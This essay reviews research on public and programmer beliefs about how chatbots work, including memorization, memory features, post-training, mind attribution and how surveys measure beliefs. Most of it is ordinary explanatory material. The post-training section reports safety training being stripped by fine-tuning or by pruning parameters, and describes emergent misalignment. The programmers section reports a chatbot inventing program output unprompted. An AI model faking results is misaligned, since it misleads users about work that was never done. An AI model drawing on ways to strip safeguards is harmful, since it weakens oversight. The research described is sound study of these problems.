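These researchers were trying to extract copies, whereas *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary requests, such as one for a tutorial or a travel blog post. On average, 8 to 15 per cent of the text that models wrote belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Fifty characters is less than a line of print, and many strings of that length are stock phrases. Only about 2.5 per cent of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of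 1,000. People writing on the same tasks generally overlapped less with the web, apart from some film reviewers who had plainly plagiarised. Stock phrases cannot explain all of the overlap, because it was nearly twice as high for news events that the models had trained on as for later ones. The exact figures are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but the distinction between what a model can reproduce and what it usually reproduces still matters. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) scores how readily models reproduce training text, relative to how readily they do so when given the start of a passage. For long matches, a model called Comma scored 0.44 with a minimal cue and 0.07 with a generic request.

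For programmers, the relevant question is how much of a coding assistant's output is someone else's code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model that had trained on certain code with one that had not. It finds that, for 0.5 per cent of functions, only the first model could reproduce the code nearly word for word. The researchers also ran the generated code and found memorised functions that a text-based plagiarism checker would miss, because they behaved like the originals but were worded differently.

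Even when a model reproduces stored text, the process is not much like looking up a record. Liu and colleagues prompted models with descriptions of scenes from books and often got back passages from other scenes. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came back for 23 different prompts. This would be a bug in a database, but it is less surprising in a network that links passages by meaning. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a good account of what these models store.

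### "It learns from my chats" and "it remembers nothing"

The memory theory has two opposite versions. One is that the system learns from everything people tell it. A participant interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* believed that users' conversations would become part of ChatGPT's knowledge base. The other is that each conversation is gone once it ends. Programmers have a good reason to believe the second version, because generating a reply does not change the model's weights, but the company may still have stored the conversation.

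Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who regularly used chatbots for emotional support. Seventeen talked about learning to shape the replies, and one said, "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Participants did this by correcting the chatbot during a conversation, asking it to memorise a change, or giving star ratings. These methods work differently, though all three might feel like training to the user. A correction goes into the context and normally lasts only as long as the conversation. A request to memorise something usually produces a saved note, which the software adds to later prompts. A star rating may have no visible effect, but the company can use it to train a future model, which would change the weights for everyone.

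According to Lin, *Users' Expectations and Practices with Agent Memory*, a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues, found that users misunderstand what the different layers of memory store and reuse. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Das and colleagues, examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved on 80 users. The system had created 96 per cent of them without the user asking, and 28 per cent contained personal data. Someone who had never told ChatGPT to remember anything could therefore reasonably, but probably wrongly, assume that it had saved nothing.

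The saved notes may also be false. People who know that a product has a memory may imagine a transcript, but the software may store only a summary written by a model, which can turn a suggestion into a fact. For example, if an assistant suggests moving a meeting to Thursday and the user changes the subject, the model may write that the meeting is on Thursday. In a later conversation, the assistant would then confidently give a day the user never agreed to.

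How much a product remembers is partly a design choice. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between how well an agent recalls what is useful to its user and how easily an attacker can extract what it has stored. They vary settings such as how aggressively the software summarises, and consider whether deleting a memory really removes it.

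A good way to test both versions of the theory is to ask what someone would have to delete to remove a particular fact from the system. Deleting the chat removes that conversation from future contexts, but a saved note may remain, and the company may keep logs for some time. If the company has already trained a model on the text, no delete button will reliably remove it from the weights. So "it remembers nothing" is wrong about most current products. People who say "it learns from my chats" are usually wrong about where the information goes and how soon it could affect the model.

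### The trained assistant

Most people who follow AI know that companies train chatbots to be polite and to refuse some requests. A common theory is that this training is a filter over a neutral core, and that removing the filter would reveal an uncensored model with its abilities intact and no opinions of its own.

Lin considers it a misconception that post-training adds a removable layer to a neutral core, because post-training changes the weights themselves. The pretrained model was not neutral either, because its training text reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote and selected it.

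DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test case because its weights are public, so people can run it without the official app's filters. It still refuses some questions when run this way, and those refusals must come from the model itself. Lin also describes a subtler effect, in which the model, given several questions in one prompt, stops reasoning step by step when it reaches a politically sensitive one. Outside groups have since altered the weights. One trained the model further on factual answers to questions it had avoided, which reduced the refusals and preserved its reasoning ability. Another removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship and reported that the model then answered political questions and performed about as well as before on standard tests.

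Lin concludes that the censorship is neither a detachable mask nor a permanent part of the model. That seems right, but the case supports the filter theory more than Lin's general argument does. Removing the censorship took technical work, but the model lost little of its ability. Liu and colleagues provide another example with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both as a base model and as a post-trained assistant. The base model readily reproduced passages from books and the assistant hardly did, but further training brought most of the copying back. Post-training had hidden the memorised text without erasing it. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that as few as ten harmful training examples could undo a model's safety training.

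"Removable" is therefore often a fair description, at least for refusals. But what lies underneath is not necessarily neutral, and in Llama's case it included large parts of memorised novels. Changing one behaviour may also change others. To check for this, Lin recommends comparing the model with and without the supposed filter on a range of behaviours and tests, while keeping any external filters the same. Outsiders usually cannot make this comparison for a closed model, and may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from an external filter.

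The main alternative is that post-training shapes a character, meaning a set of tendencies that carry over from one kind of task to another. The best evidence for this comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write insecure code and found that they began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in a control experiment where the code was equally insecure but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The models seem to have learned what the original examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

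OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. It identified patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned personas, one of which, a "toxic persona" feature, could be used to predict whether a model would show the effect. Training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its earlier behaviour. These results are hard to explain if post-training only adds separate rules about separate topics. They also suggest that the character can be quite shallow, since it took fairly little training to change it and even less to change it back.

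Anthropic has openly adopted the character view. In *Claude's new constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, the company mostly explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways and reserves firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. It also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, generally even over its other ethical commitments, because training might have given a current model flawed values or mistaken views. The constitution is good evidence of the character Anthropic intends, but only tests of the model can show whether training produced it.

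Users have their own versions of both views. One participant in the study by Volpato and colleagues felt that certain versions of Claude had "moral character like virtue even". Another said that ChatGPT's attempts at informality were like a father trying to use his children's slang. Others thought of a chatbot as objective, and one liked that it had no ideology to impose. This last user attributes the neutral core to the finished assistant, but a company that trains an assistant to sound balanced has to decide what counts as balance.

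### The mind theory

The strongest claim people make about a chatbot is that it believes, wants or feels things. Lin points out that chat interfaces and post-training encourage this impression by favouring first-person replies in a socially reassuring tone. Someone who describes a bad day and reads "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" has to make some effort to think of the reply as the output of a probability distribution.

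Many users don't settle on one view of what a chatbot is. In interviews by Volpato and colleagues, 22 of the 24 participants had what the researchers call an "artificial human" mental model, which combines human-like and machine-like qualities. April (a pseudonym) felt safe from judgement because a chatbot "can't have thoughts or feelings or opinions of its own", but also worried in the same interview that "it wants to tell you what like you want to hear". Another participant, Syrl, said that the replies were merely generative and that the system did not understand on "a semantic or an emotional level", which Syrl found "a bit difficult to face". Syrl also called the chatbot "my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend".

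These people can hold both views consistently because their statements answer different questions. "It's generative" is a belief about the mechanism, while "it's my friend" may describe a habit or a role in someone's life. A participant called Leigh talked about suspending belief to feel that the conversation was with a friend, much as people cry at films without thinking that the characters exist. April's "wants" may be shorthand for a tendency that training produced, as when people say a car doesn't want to start. A contradiction arises only if someone relies on the friend for something that the mechanism, as they understand it, could not provide. For example, a person might think a chatbot has no concern for anyone and still expect it to notice that they are in danger because it cares.

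Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether language models have an inner life. Sceptics such as Lin point to the models' lack of a body, continued learning and a stable internal state. They can also explain why a chatbot would talk about feelings without having any. Its training text contains many sentences in which people describe their feelings, and a model that predicts that text well will produce similar sentences. On this view, training would lead a chatbot to talk fluently about an inner life whether or not it had one.

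People who take the possibility of machine minds more seriously often start from functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. If that is right, neither being made of silicon nor having learned by predicting text rules out a mind. Defenders of this view can also reply that the items on the sceptics' list describe current products and could change, since developers can put a model in a robot or let it go on learning. These arguments don't show that any existing chatbot feels anything, and a functionalist may well conclude that today's systems lack the relevant organisation. The main disagreement is over whether the right organisation would be enough, or whether a mind also needs something that living bodies have and computers don't. Progress in engineering alone will not settle that, because the two sides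 could agree that a system passes every test of ability and still disagree about whether it has a mind.

Both sides should therefore be wary of what a chatbot says about itself. Given how companies train these systems, a chatbot could easily write "I enjoyed this conversation" without having enjoyed anything. A company can also train a model to deny that it has feelings, so a denial is poor evidence too.

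## How surveys and interviews measure what people believe

What people say they believe depends heavily on how a researcher asks. In August 2025, pollsters gave US adults four descriptions of what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and 45 per cent chose the one about looking up an answer in a database. In an earlier study, thousands of Americans came up with their own metaphors for how AI works, and only about 14 per cent compared it to something like a search engine or a library. The question format probably explains much of this gap, because recognising a plausible description in a list is much easier than thinking one up. It cannot explain all of it, since the samples and dates also differ.

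Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families. In interviews and open-text questions, the researcher prompts people to state their beliefs. In think-aloud and teach-back tasks, people lead more, by commenting on what they are doing or explaining the system to someone else. Comprehension scales and prediction tests collect judgements that a researcher can score, while drawing and card-sorting tasks produce an object to analyse. Writing with colleagues, Sanchez, who also led a review of 88 studies of this kind, argues that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare. For instance, a comprehension scale presupposes that people already hold the belief in a form they can recognise in someone else's words, whereas people in an interview may be working out a theory for the first time.

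### Fixed answers

For the August 2025 survey, the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 adults, weighted the results to match the US population, and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their published analysis focuses on attitudes, including attitudes to regulation, but they also released the data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses the data to analyse the answers to four questions about what chatbots do and how they work.

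| Question | Answer Mishra counts as correct | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Play video games (5%), control robots (5%), manage spreadsheets (4%) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules (33%), people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What happens when someone asks a question? | It guesses the next words from learned patterns (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%), it follows a script (21%), a human writes the answer (6%) |
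| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up (51%) | It creates images in its mind (21%), too many questions overwhelm it (18%) |

The question about what happens when someone asks a question comes closest to testing beliefs about the mechanism, but the answer marked correct is itself a folk theory, the autocomplete theory. Respondents can get it right by knowing only the slogan. Those who have watched ChatGPT search the web and cite what it found may choose the database answer and be marked wrong, even though that answer is partly right for a product with search.

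Some respondents may have chosen the database option because it matches how they use chatbots, without having any view about how chatbots produce their answers. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 68 per cent of the 239 people asked said they used language models to find facts quickly, "like a search engine".

The question about learning has a similar flaw. The answer scored as correct describes pretraining, but "people typed in answers to millions of questions" exaggerates a real part of post-training. So the 39 per cent who answered correctly identified the largest stage of training, which is easier than understanding how training works.

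The hallucination question mostly tests vocabulary. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but a person can catch a chatbot inventing a book title without ever having heard the technical term. Mishra also notes that non-users did slightly better than users, by 52 per cent to 49. With groups of this size, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Guessing complicates any question with four options. On the question about what happens when someone asks a question, the four shares add up to 100 per cent, so people who had no idea apparently had to pick something. Let k be the share of people who know the answer, and suppose that everyone else guesses evenly among the four options. Then

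0.28 = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k = 0.04. On this reading, only 4 per cent of US adults know that a chatbot predicts words.

That reading doesn't fit the other answers. If 96 per cent of people were guessing evenly among the four options, each wrong option would attract 24 per cent, but only 6 per cent chose the human. People guessing evenly could therefore make up at most 4 × 6 = 24 per cent of the sample. They would contribute at most 6 points to the correct answer, so at least 22 per cent of the sample chose it for some other reason. The easy question about what chatbots do gives a similar limit. Only 4 per cent chose its least popular option, spreadsheets, so at most 16 per cent of people were clicking at random. This result also suggests that many of the 6 per cent who chose the human do not believe that somebody is typing the replies.

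These limits depend on how people guess. Someone who is unsure might rule out the human option as absurd and pick at random from the other three. Since 21 per cent chose the script, up to 63 per cent of the sample could have guessed this way. That would leave as few as 7 per cent who chose next-word prediction, and 24 per cent who chose the database, for some other reason, which could be a half-remembered headline rather than knowledge.

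The 17-point gap between the database answer and the next-word answer is a more reliable result. Under both assumptions, guessing adds the same amount to each answer, so it cannot explain the gap. People who were unsure may have leaned towards the database answer because it sounded plausible. In that case, some of the 45 per cent did favour the database theory, but only weakly.

Regular users did no better than everyone else. Mishra found that 27 per cent of them chose the next-word answer and 44 per cent chose the database. If the regular users are the roughly 30 per cent of the sample who used chatbots at least sometimes, there were about 700 of them, and the margin of error on their answers is more than five points. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from using chatbots, but it could miss a small one. A large benefit would be surprising, because someone who asks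 for the boiling point of ethanol sees much the same screen whether the system retrieved the number or generated it. Frequent users did better on the question about how AI learns, but people can pick that up from the news.

Researchers can't measure people's knowledge just by asking them to rate it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people who scored well on knowledge questions tended to hold different views from people who called themselves advanced or expert.

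Fixed answers work even less well for beliefs about minds. According to Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47 per cent of 353 US adults said in September 2025 that their main AI assistant probably or definitely does not have intentions. Someone who says "wants" as shorthand, as April may have done, could honestly answer either way. The other 53 per cent do not necessarily believe in machine intentions, since some may have been unsure.

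### Metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people supply their own answers. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___." They told participants they were interested in how people were thinking and that accuracy didn't matter. After removing unusable answers, they had 11,790 metaphors.

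A language model then turned each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program used these lists to find 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of the groups.

| Share of metaphors | What people compared AI to |
|---|---|
| 10% each | A tool; a brain |
| 9% | A search engine |
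| 8% each | An assistant; a robot |
| 7% | A computer |
| 5% each | A library; a force that will shape the future |
| 4% each | A genie; a mirror; a child |
| 3% each | A synthesizer (someone or something that combines elements into something new); a teacher |
| 2% each | A friend; a life form; an animal; an unexplored realm |
| 1% each | A god; a character from folklore |
| 0.5% | A thief |

The groups are based on the things people mentioned, which only loosely match theories of how AI works. The animal group includes several people who compared AI to a dog that learns tricks through rewards, a fairly good description of reinforcement learning. It also includes a comparison to a tame wolf that might turn dangerous, and a remark that humans and AI are "just different breeds of parrots". No group corresponds to autocomplete, although one participant described "a computer predicting the next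 word". Few people may have held that theory in 2023 and 2024, or the clustering may have spread their answers among those about computers, mirrors and parrots.

Even when researchers asked people how AI works, many described what it can do or what they feared it would do instead of explaining a mechanism. Calling AI a "tool" describes a use, calling it a "thief" is usually a complaint about jobs or artists' work, and calling it a force that will shape the future is a prediction.

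Cheng and colleagues also scored how human-like each metaphor was, using an automatic measure called AnthroScore. It relies on RoBERTa, a language model that fills in a missing word. The program hides the word "AI" in a sentence and compares the probabilities of the pronouns that could replace it:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

Suppose that for "AI is a teacher" the model gives "he" a probability of 0.5, "she" 0.3 and "it" 0.1. The score is ln 8, or about 2.1. Any metaphor that scores above zero counts as human-like, and the researchers tracked the share of metaphors that did.

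The formula measures a feature of the sentence, and inferring a belief from that feature is unreliable. One participant compared AI to a detective who collects clues and uses them to make a prediction. The participant may think of AI as a kind of person, or may just have needed a quick way to describe a system that combines evidence.

To score each metaphor for warmth, the researchers took the average position of words that people associate with warmth, subtracted the average position of words for coldness, and measured how closely the metaphor pointed in the resulting direction. They scored competence the same way. Some results are odd. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" came out warm, while a comparison to "a forever friend" who can't get up and leave came out cold. Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers, as long as they don't all skew in the same direction.

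Over the study period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while average competence fell by 8 per cent. These are relative changes, so on the warmth scale, which runs from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would be an increase of 40 per cent. People became more likely to describe AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to describe it as a computer or search engine. Companies were advertising their products as assistants at the time, so some participants may have been repeating the advertising.

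Different people answered each month, so the trends do not show individuals changing their minds. Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but people aged 65 and over made up less than 3 per cent of it in every month they list, and about two-thirds of all participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The mix of participants also changed, with white participants falling from 74 per cent of the first month's sample to 61 per cent of the following April's. Because other participants were more likely to use human-like metaphors, this shift could have produced some of the rise, but it can hardly have produced most of it. Even if everyone else had been twice as likely as white participants to use a human-like metaphor, the shift would have raised the overall share by only about 10 per cent of its initial value.

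The metaphors also helped a little to predict people's trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups raised this to 15 per cent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21. For willingness to adopt AI, the final figure was 18 per cent. Cheng and colleagues describe this as strong prediction and correctly point out that it is 75 to 80 per cent more than demographics and use explain alone, but about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained. The measures also overlap, since one of the three trust questions asked whether AI would have a positive effect on most people, and a person who thinks so is likely to choose a warm metaphor. Most effects were weak. The clearest exception was "thief", which went with markedly lower trust, but only 57 people used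 it.

The study is best read now as a record of the first year or so after ChatGPT became popular. Its list of products included Bard, a name that Google dropped in early 2024. Chatbot use has grown considerably since then. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults found that 49 per cent use them. Open-ended questions have also become harder to run, because participants can ask a chatbot for a metaphor. Cheng and colleagues blocked copying and pasting, generated 100 metaphors with ChatGPT, and removed 276 answers that resembled them too closely. One answer they kept, about "a vast, intricate library" whose books constantly rewrite themselves, still reads much like chatbot prose. If too many such answers get through, the results will reflect how ChatGPT describes itself rather than what people believe about it.

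People may also answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first. Bullock, Landay and Bernstein (2026), in *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design*, addressed this weakness by separating the metaphors people produce from the ones they endorse. In August and September 2024, 100 ChatGPT users each suggested two metaphors for their experience of it, which gave 184 usable metaphors. One compared ChatGPT to a Taco Bell meal, which is great now but "you're gonna pay for it later". In January 2025, about 300 other users each rated 30 of these metaphors on how well they matched their own experience.

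The highest-rated metaphor was that ChatGPT is a tool "because you can use it for work", with an average of 4.36 out of 5. An encyclopedia, a toolbox and two versions of a library followed, with averages between 3.86 and 3.94. The order of those four means little because each average has a standard error of about 0.15. Every metaphor that used the word "assistant" was in the top quarter. By this method, users in early 2025 mostly saw ChatGPT as a useful source of information. The earlier study gives a rather different impression, because friend and teacher metaphors became more frequent over time, although they were never very common.

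Researchers can use ratings to estimate how widely people share an idea that only one person wrote down, but ratings favor bland statements because they are easy to agree with. Hardly anyone who uses ChatGPT, for example, would deny that it can be useful for work. The reason attached to a metaphor also affects its rating. Users rated YouTube as a "community" 4.04 when the reason was that they could find creators on almost any topic, and 3.31 when the reason was that there are lots of people to connect with. A list of metaphors without reasons would have hidden that difference, as well as the difference between a person who calls ChatGPT a library because it contains a lot and one who thinks it literally stores books.

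Metaphors may still be related to behaviour. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask a chatbot for a judgement or decision on a personal matter, such as whether a relationship is right for them. In one study, participants who gave warmer metaphors for AI before chatting with it made more of these requests, though this correlation does not establish that the metaphors led to the requests. In another part of the research, 52 people donated chat histories totalling about 140,000 prompts. They had underestimated how often they asked for such judgements, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis. People can evidently be wrong about their own past requests, which are much easier to observe than a model's computations.

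### Interviews and focus groups

An interviewer can ask people what they mean. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees in the United States and India lacked clear words for how chatbots process information, so they used words for what humans do, such as "thinking". An automatic measure of human-likeness might count this as a belief that chatbots have minds. An interviewer can find out whether the person believes the chatbot is pondering the question or has merely noticed that some chatbots display the word "Thinking" while they prepare a reply.

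Researchers can also interview people while they use the system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review, notes that researchers often combine structured interviews with probing questions during a task such as searching the web. The review treats a good mental model as one that helps people simulate a system in their heads and recognise its limits. A question such as "What do you expect to happen now?" tests for this.

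Focus groups help researchers find out where folk theories come from. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed discussions among laypeople about generative AI chatbots. Participants had theories about how a chatbot works, where its knowledge comes from, what characteristics it has, and what users could expect from it. They had built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Li and colleagues found that the theories shaped people's strategies for using chatbots.

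People reasonably draw on terminology, experience and comparisons with familiar objects to understand language models, but each can mislead them. The phrase "machine learning" might suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation. Experience shows only how one product handles one person's requests, and the product may change next month. People who think of a chatbot as a library may assume that somebody chose its contents and separated fiction from nonfiction.

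The main drawback of a focus group is that participants hear one another. If someone says early on that a chatbot is basically Google, others may adopt the phrase or keep a more unusual idea to themselves. Smaller groups reduce this problem but don't remove it. Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues held nine focus groups with 24 middle-school students, on average fewer than three per group, to explore how they think about AI.

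Small interview samples also can't reliably show what percentage of a population holds a belief. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) drew on 21 interviews to identify four mental models of how chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT work with the services around them. These are a useful list of possibilities, but a group of 21 could easily have missed a rare fifth model, and the interviews can't show which of the four is most common in the population.

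Such a list would, however, help someone write a better poll. The Searchlight question offered database lookup and next-word prediction as answers, but not a system that searches for information and then writes a reply. An interviewer would probably have heard that answer within a day or two and could have told the pollsters before they finalized the options.

### Predictions, drawings and teach-back

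Surveys and interviews usually ask people to describe a system, which favours people who describe things well. But users form their mental models mostly by observing it, as Schrills and Franke note in *How to Answer Why* (2020). A prediction test is closer to that experience. The researcher describes a situation and asks what will happen, without mentioning databases or probabilities.

The answers are most informative when rival theories lead to different predictions. For a chatbot with search turned off, a researcher could use tests like these:

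| Request | Looks up records | Follows a script | Generates likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biography of an invented person | Finds no match | Gives a stock reply | May invent a life story or decline |
| The same question in ten new chats | Gives the same answer | Gives the same wording | May vary the wording and sometimes the facts |
| A poem about the user's broken toaster | Has nothing to return | Has no suitable line | Writes a poem |

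Someone who chose the database in the Searchlight survey might still expect a chatbot to write the toaster poem. Their database theory probably covers only factual questions, so it would be unfair to treat it as a theory of everything a chatbot does. But if they expect a request for an invented person's biography to return no match, the theory causes a practical problem, because a fluent life story will look to them like evidence that its subject exists.

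Prediction tests would suit technical users particularly well, since many of them can recite the approved description of language models. A researcher could show programmers a project with a fake password in a file listed in .gitignore, then ask whether a coding agent can read that file. A programmer who writes "It's just predicting tokens" on a survey may get this wrong, because the answer depends on the agent's permissions and tools.

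The answers are hard to mark. The model's replies vary, so the researcher has to run each test many times and ask people how often they expect a result, or at least whether it could happen. Products also change. If a model has learned to decline when it doesn't recognise a name, the database theory's prediction about the invented biography will look right. And people can predict correctly without an accurate theory of the mechanism, as Norman's calculator users did with the CLEAR key.

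Researchers can also infer predictions from what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI system reveal more about their mental models than they consciously report. It cites an earlier study of a cooperative word-guessing game in which people tended to revise their models after the AI did something unexpected. With a chatbot, the equivalent record might include whether people check a date, rephrase a question or start a new chat after a bad answer. But each of these actions has several possible explanations. A person may not check a date because they trust the database they imagine the chatbot uses, or because the date doesn't matter much to them.

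Drawing is better suited to beliefs about where things happen. A researcher might ask someone to draw the path of a message from the keyboard to the reply, and then mark everywhere a copy remains. To do this, the person has to decide whether the model runs on the phone or on a company's computers, whether it is connected to the web, and whether saved notes are inside it or stored separately. Many people have never considered these questions, which a multiple-choice item would not reveal. But people also feel pressure to draw something, so a box labelled "database" may be a guess. The researcher should ask about each box before counting it as a belief.

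In a teach-back task, a person explains the system to someone who is supposed to know nothing about it. This tends to expose gaps that a short answer would hide, because the pupil can keep asking questions. Suppose a programmer says that a chatbot predicts the next token. The pupil asks how it knows today's weather, and the programmer has to bring in search. The pupil then asks how it remembered their dog's name from last week. If the programmer replies that it must have learned the name by updating its weights, the researcher has found a mistaken theory of memory in someone who would have answered the Searchlight question correctly.

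## What programmers and AI researchers believe

A programmer can explain next-token prediction correctly and still paste in a link the chatbot can't open. Technical knowledge corrects some mistakes, but people who have it may still not know what a particular product can do, and it can give them more sophisticated reasons for false beliefs. AI researchers know more about the mechanism than most programmers, yet they disagree about whether to call these systems intelligent and whether future ones will have goals of their own.

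### What programmers expect of a chatbot

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for mistaken expectations in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their transcripts. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and its settings are public. It could not search the web, run code, accept files, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so users who asked for any of these may have misunderstood what it could do.

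In the first version of the study, the researchers read 500 Python conversations and found 50 with a possible misconception. The most common, with 20 cases, was that the chatbot could open web pages or knew what was on them. One user linked to a dataset about the Titanic's passengers and asked for help predicting who survived. Another wanted a weather chart for the port of Genoa on a particular day. A third, who had just received a program, wrote "make the code run and check for input 5".

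Requests for debugging were harder to interpret. Users asked the chatbot to remove every error from a program, or asked whether the program would work, which is often impossible to know without running it, since it might fail only because the user's computer lacks a library. O'Brien and colleagues first counted 14 such requests as possible misconceptions, but the people rating the conversations could not agree on what the users believed. Someone who writes "Remove all errors" might think the chatbot tests code, or might just be asking it to be thorough. Many users also pasted in the error message they had received, which suggests they knew the chatbot could not produce it.

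For an enlarged version in 2026, the researchers kept only eight kinds of misconception that show up clearly in what people type. A language model screened 11,429 Python conversations and flagged 754. The researchers checked these by hand and found a possible misconception in 450, or about 4 per cent of all those screened. The share of users with a misconception could be higher, because someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot always gives the same answer leaves no trace of it unless they ask twice. It could also be lower, because someone who pastes in a link may only be testing whether it works. WildChat is anonymous and some of the prompts look like homework, so the researchers can't tell how often professional programmers make these mistakes.

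The chatbot seldom corrected users. O'Brien and colleagues found explicit refusals in only a minority of the 450 conversations. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest for those where the chatbot could most easily fake the result. A text-only chatbot can't easily fake a chart, but it can write what a program would probably print, and in one conversation the chatbot did this unprompted. A user who sees plausible output has good reason to think the program ran.

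Many current products do search the web and run code, so a lot of these expectations would now be correct. Even in 2023, whether OpenAI's chatbot could run code depended on the user's subscription, because the company first offered its Python interpreter as an option for paying customers and only later turned it on by default. A programmer could not work out which version they had from knowing about neural networks. The logs contain much clearer evidence of mistakes about products than about models, although people are less likely to reveal a wrong theory of the model in a prompt.

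### Politeness, tips and expert personas

Programmers also have theories about how to word a request. Some say "please", some give orders or make threats, some promise the model a tip, and many begin by telling it that it is an expert. The naive reason for offering a tip is that the model wants money. The technical reason is that the model learned from human writing, and people who expect to be paid may do better work, so promising payment should make the model more likely to produce better work. Similarly, someone might write "You are an expert mathematician" to flatter the model or to steer it towards the kind of text that experts write. Learning about pretraining could replace the naive reason with the technical one without changing the habit.

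A large test found no clear benefit from offering models tips, although the technical reason for doing so is plausible. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a grid. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Models promised 50 cents per correct answer got 68.6 per cent right, and models told they would not be paid got 68.1 per cent. When the models were also told they were human participants, they got 68.6 per cent right with or without the promise of payment. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so the test would probably have detected a benefit of more than about three percentage points.

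Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed process, but their data don't establish this. The wording of a prompt changes the context and therefore the output probabilities, and a reasoning model can write more or fewer tokens before it answers. They tested one promise on short puzzles with exact answers, so a promise might still affect other things, such as the length of an essay.

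Tests of politeness have given contradictory results. Dobariya and Kumar (*Mind Your Tone*, 2025) rewrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o got 84.8 per cent right when the prompt was very rude and 80.8 per cent when it was very polite, a difference equivalent to two questions. Cai, Shen and colleagues (*Does Tone Change the Answer?*, 2025) used 1,446 questions and three models, and asked each question ten times in each tone. The polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Rudeness tended to lower accuracy, but the effect was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and it mostly disappeared when they pooled the subjects. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (*No Universal Courtesy*, 2026) tested five models in English,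 Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved the average quality of replies by up to 11 per cent, but not in every language or model.

Wording can have large effects on single questions even when its average effect is near zero. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put hard science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times each, beginning either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". On some questions one wording beat the other by as much as 60 percentage points, but each wording did better on about as many questions as the other, and they came out even overall. With 100 attempts per wording, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance does not explain a 60-point gap. The researchers tried only one polite sentence and one order, so the gap may have little to do with politeness. A different polite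 sentence might have had the opposite effect on the same question.

None of these experiments included threats of harm, which differ from orders and insults, so the results are not evidence for or against the habit of threatening models.

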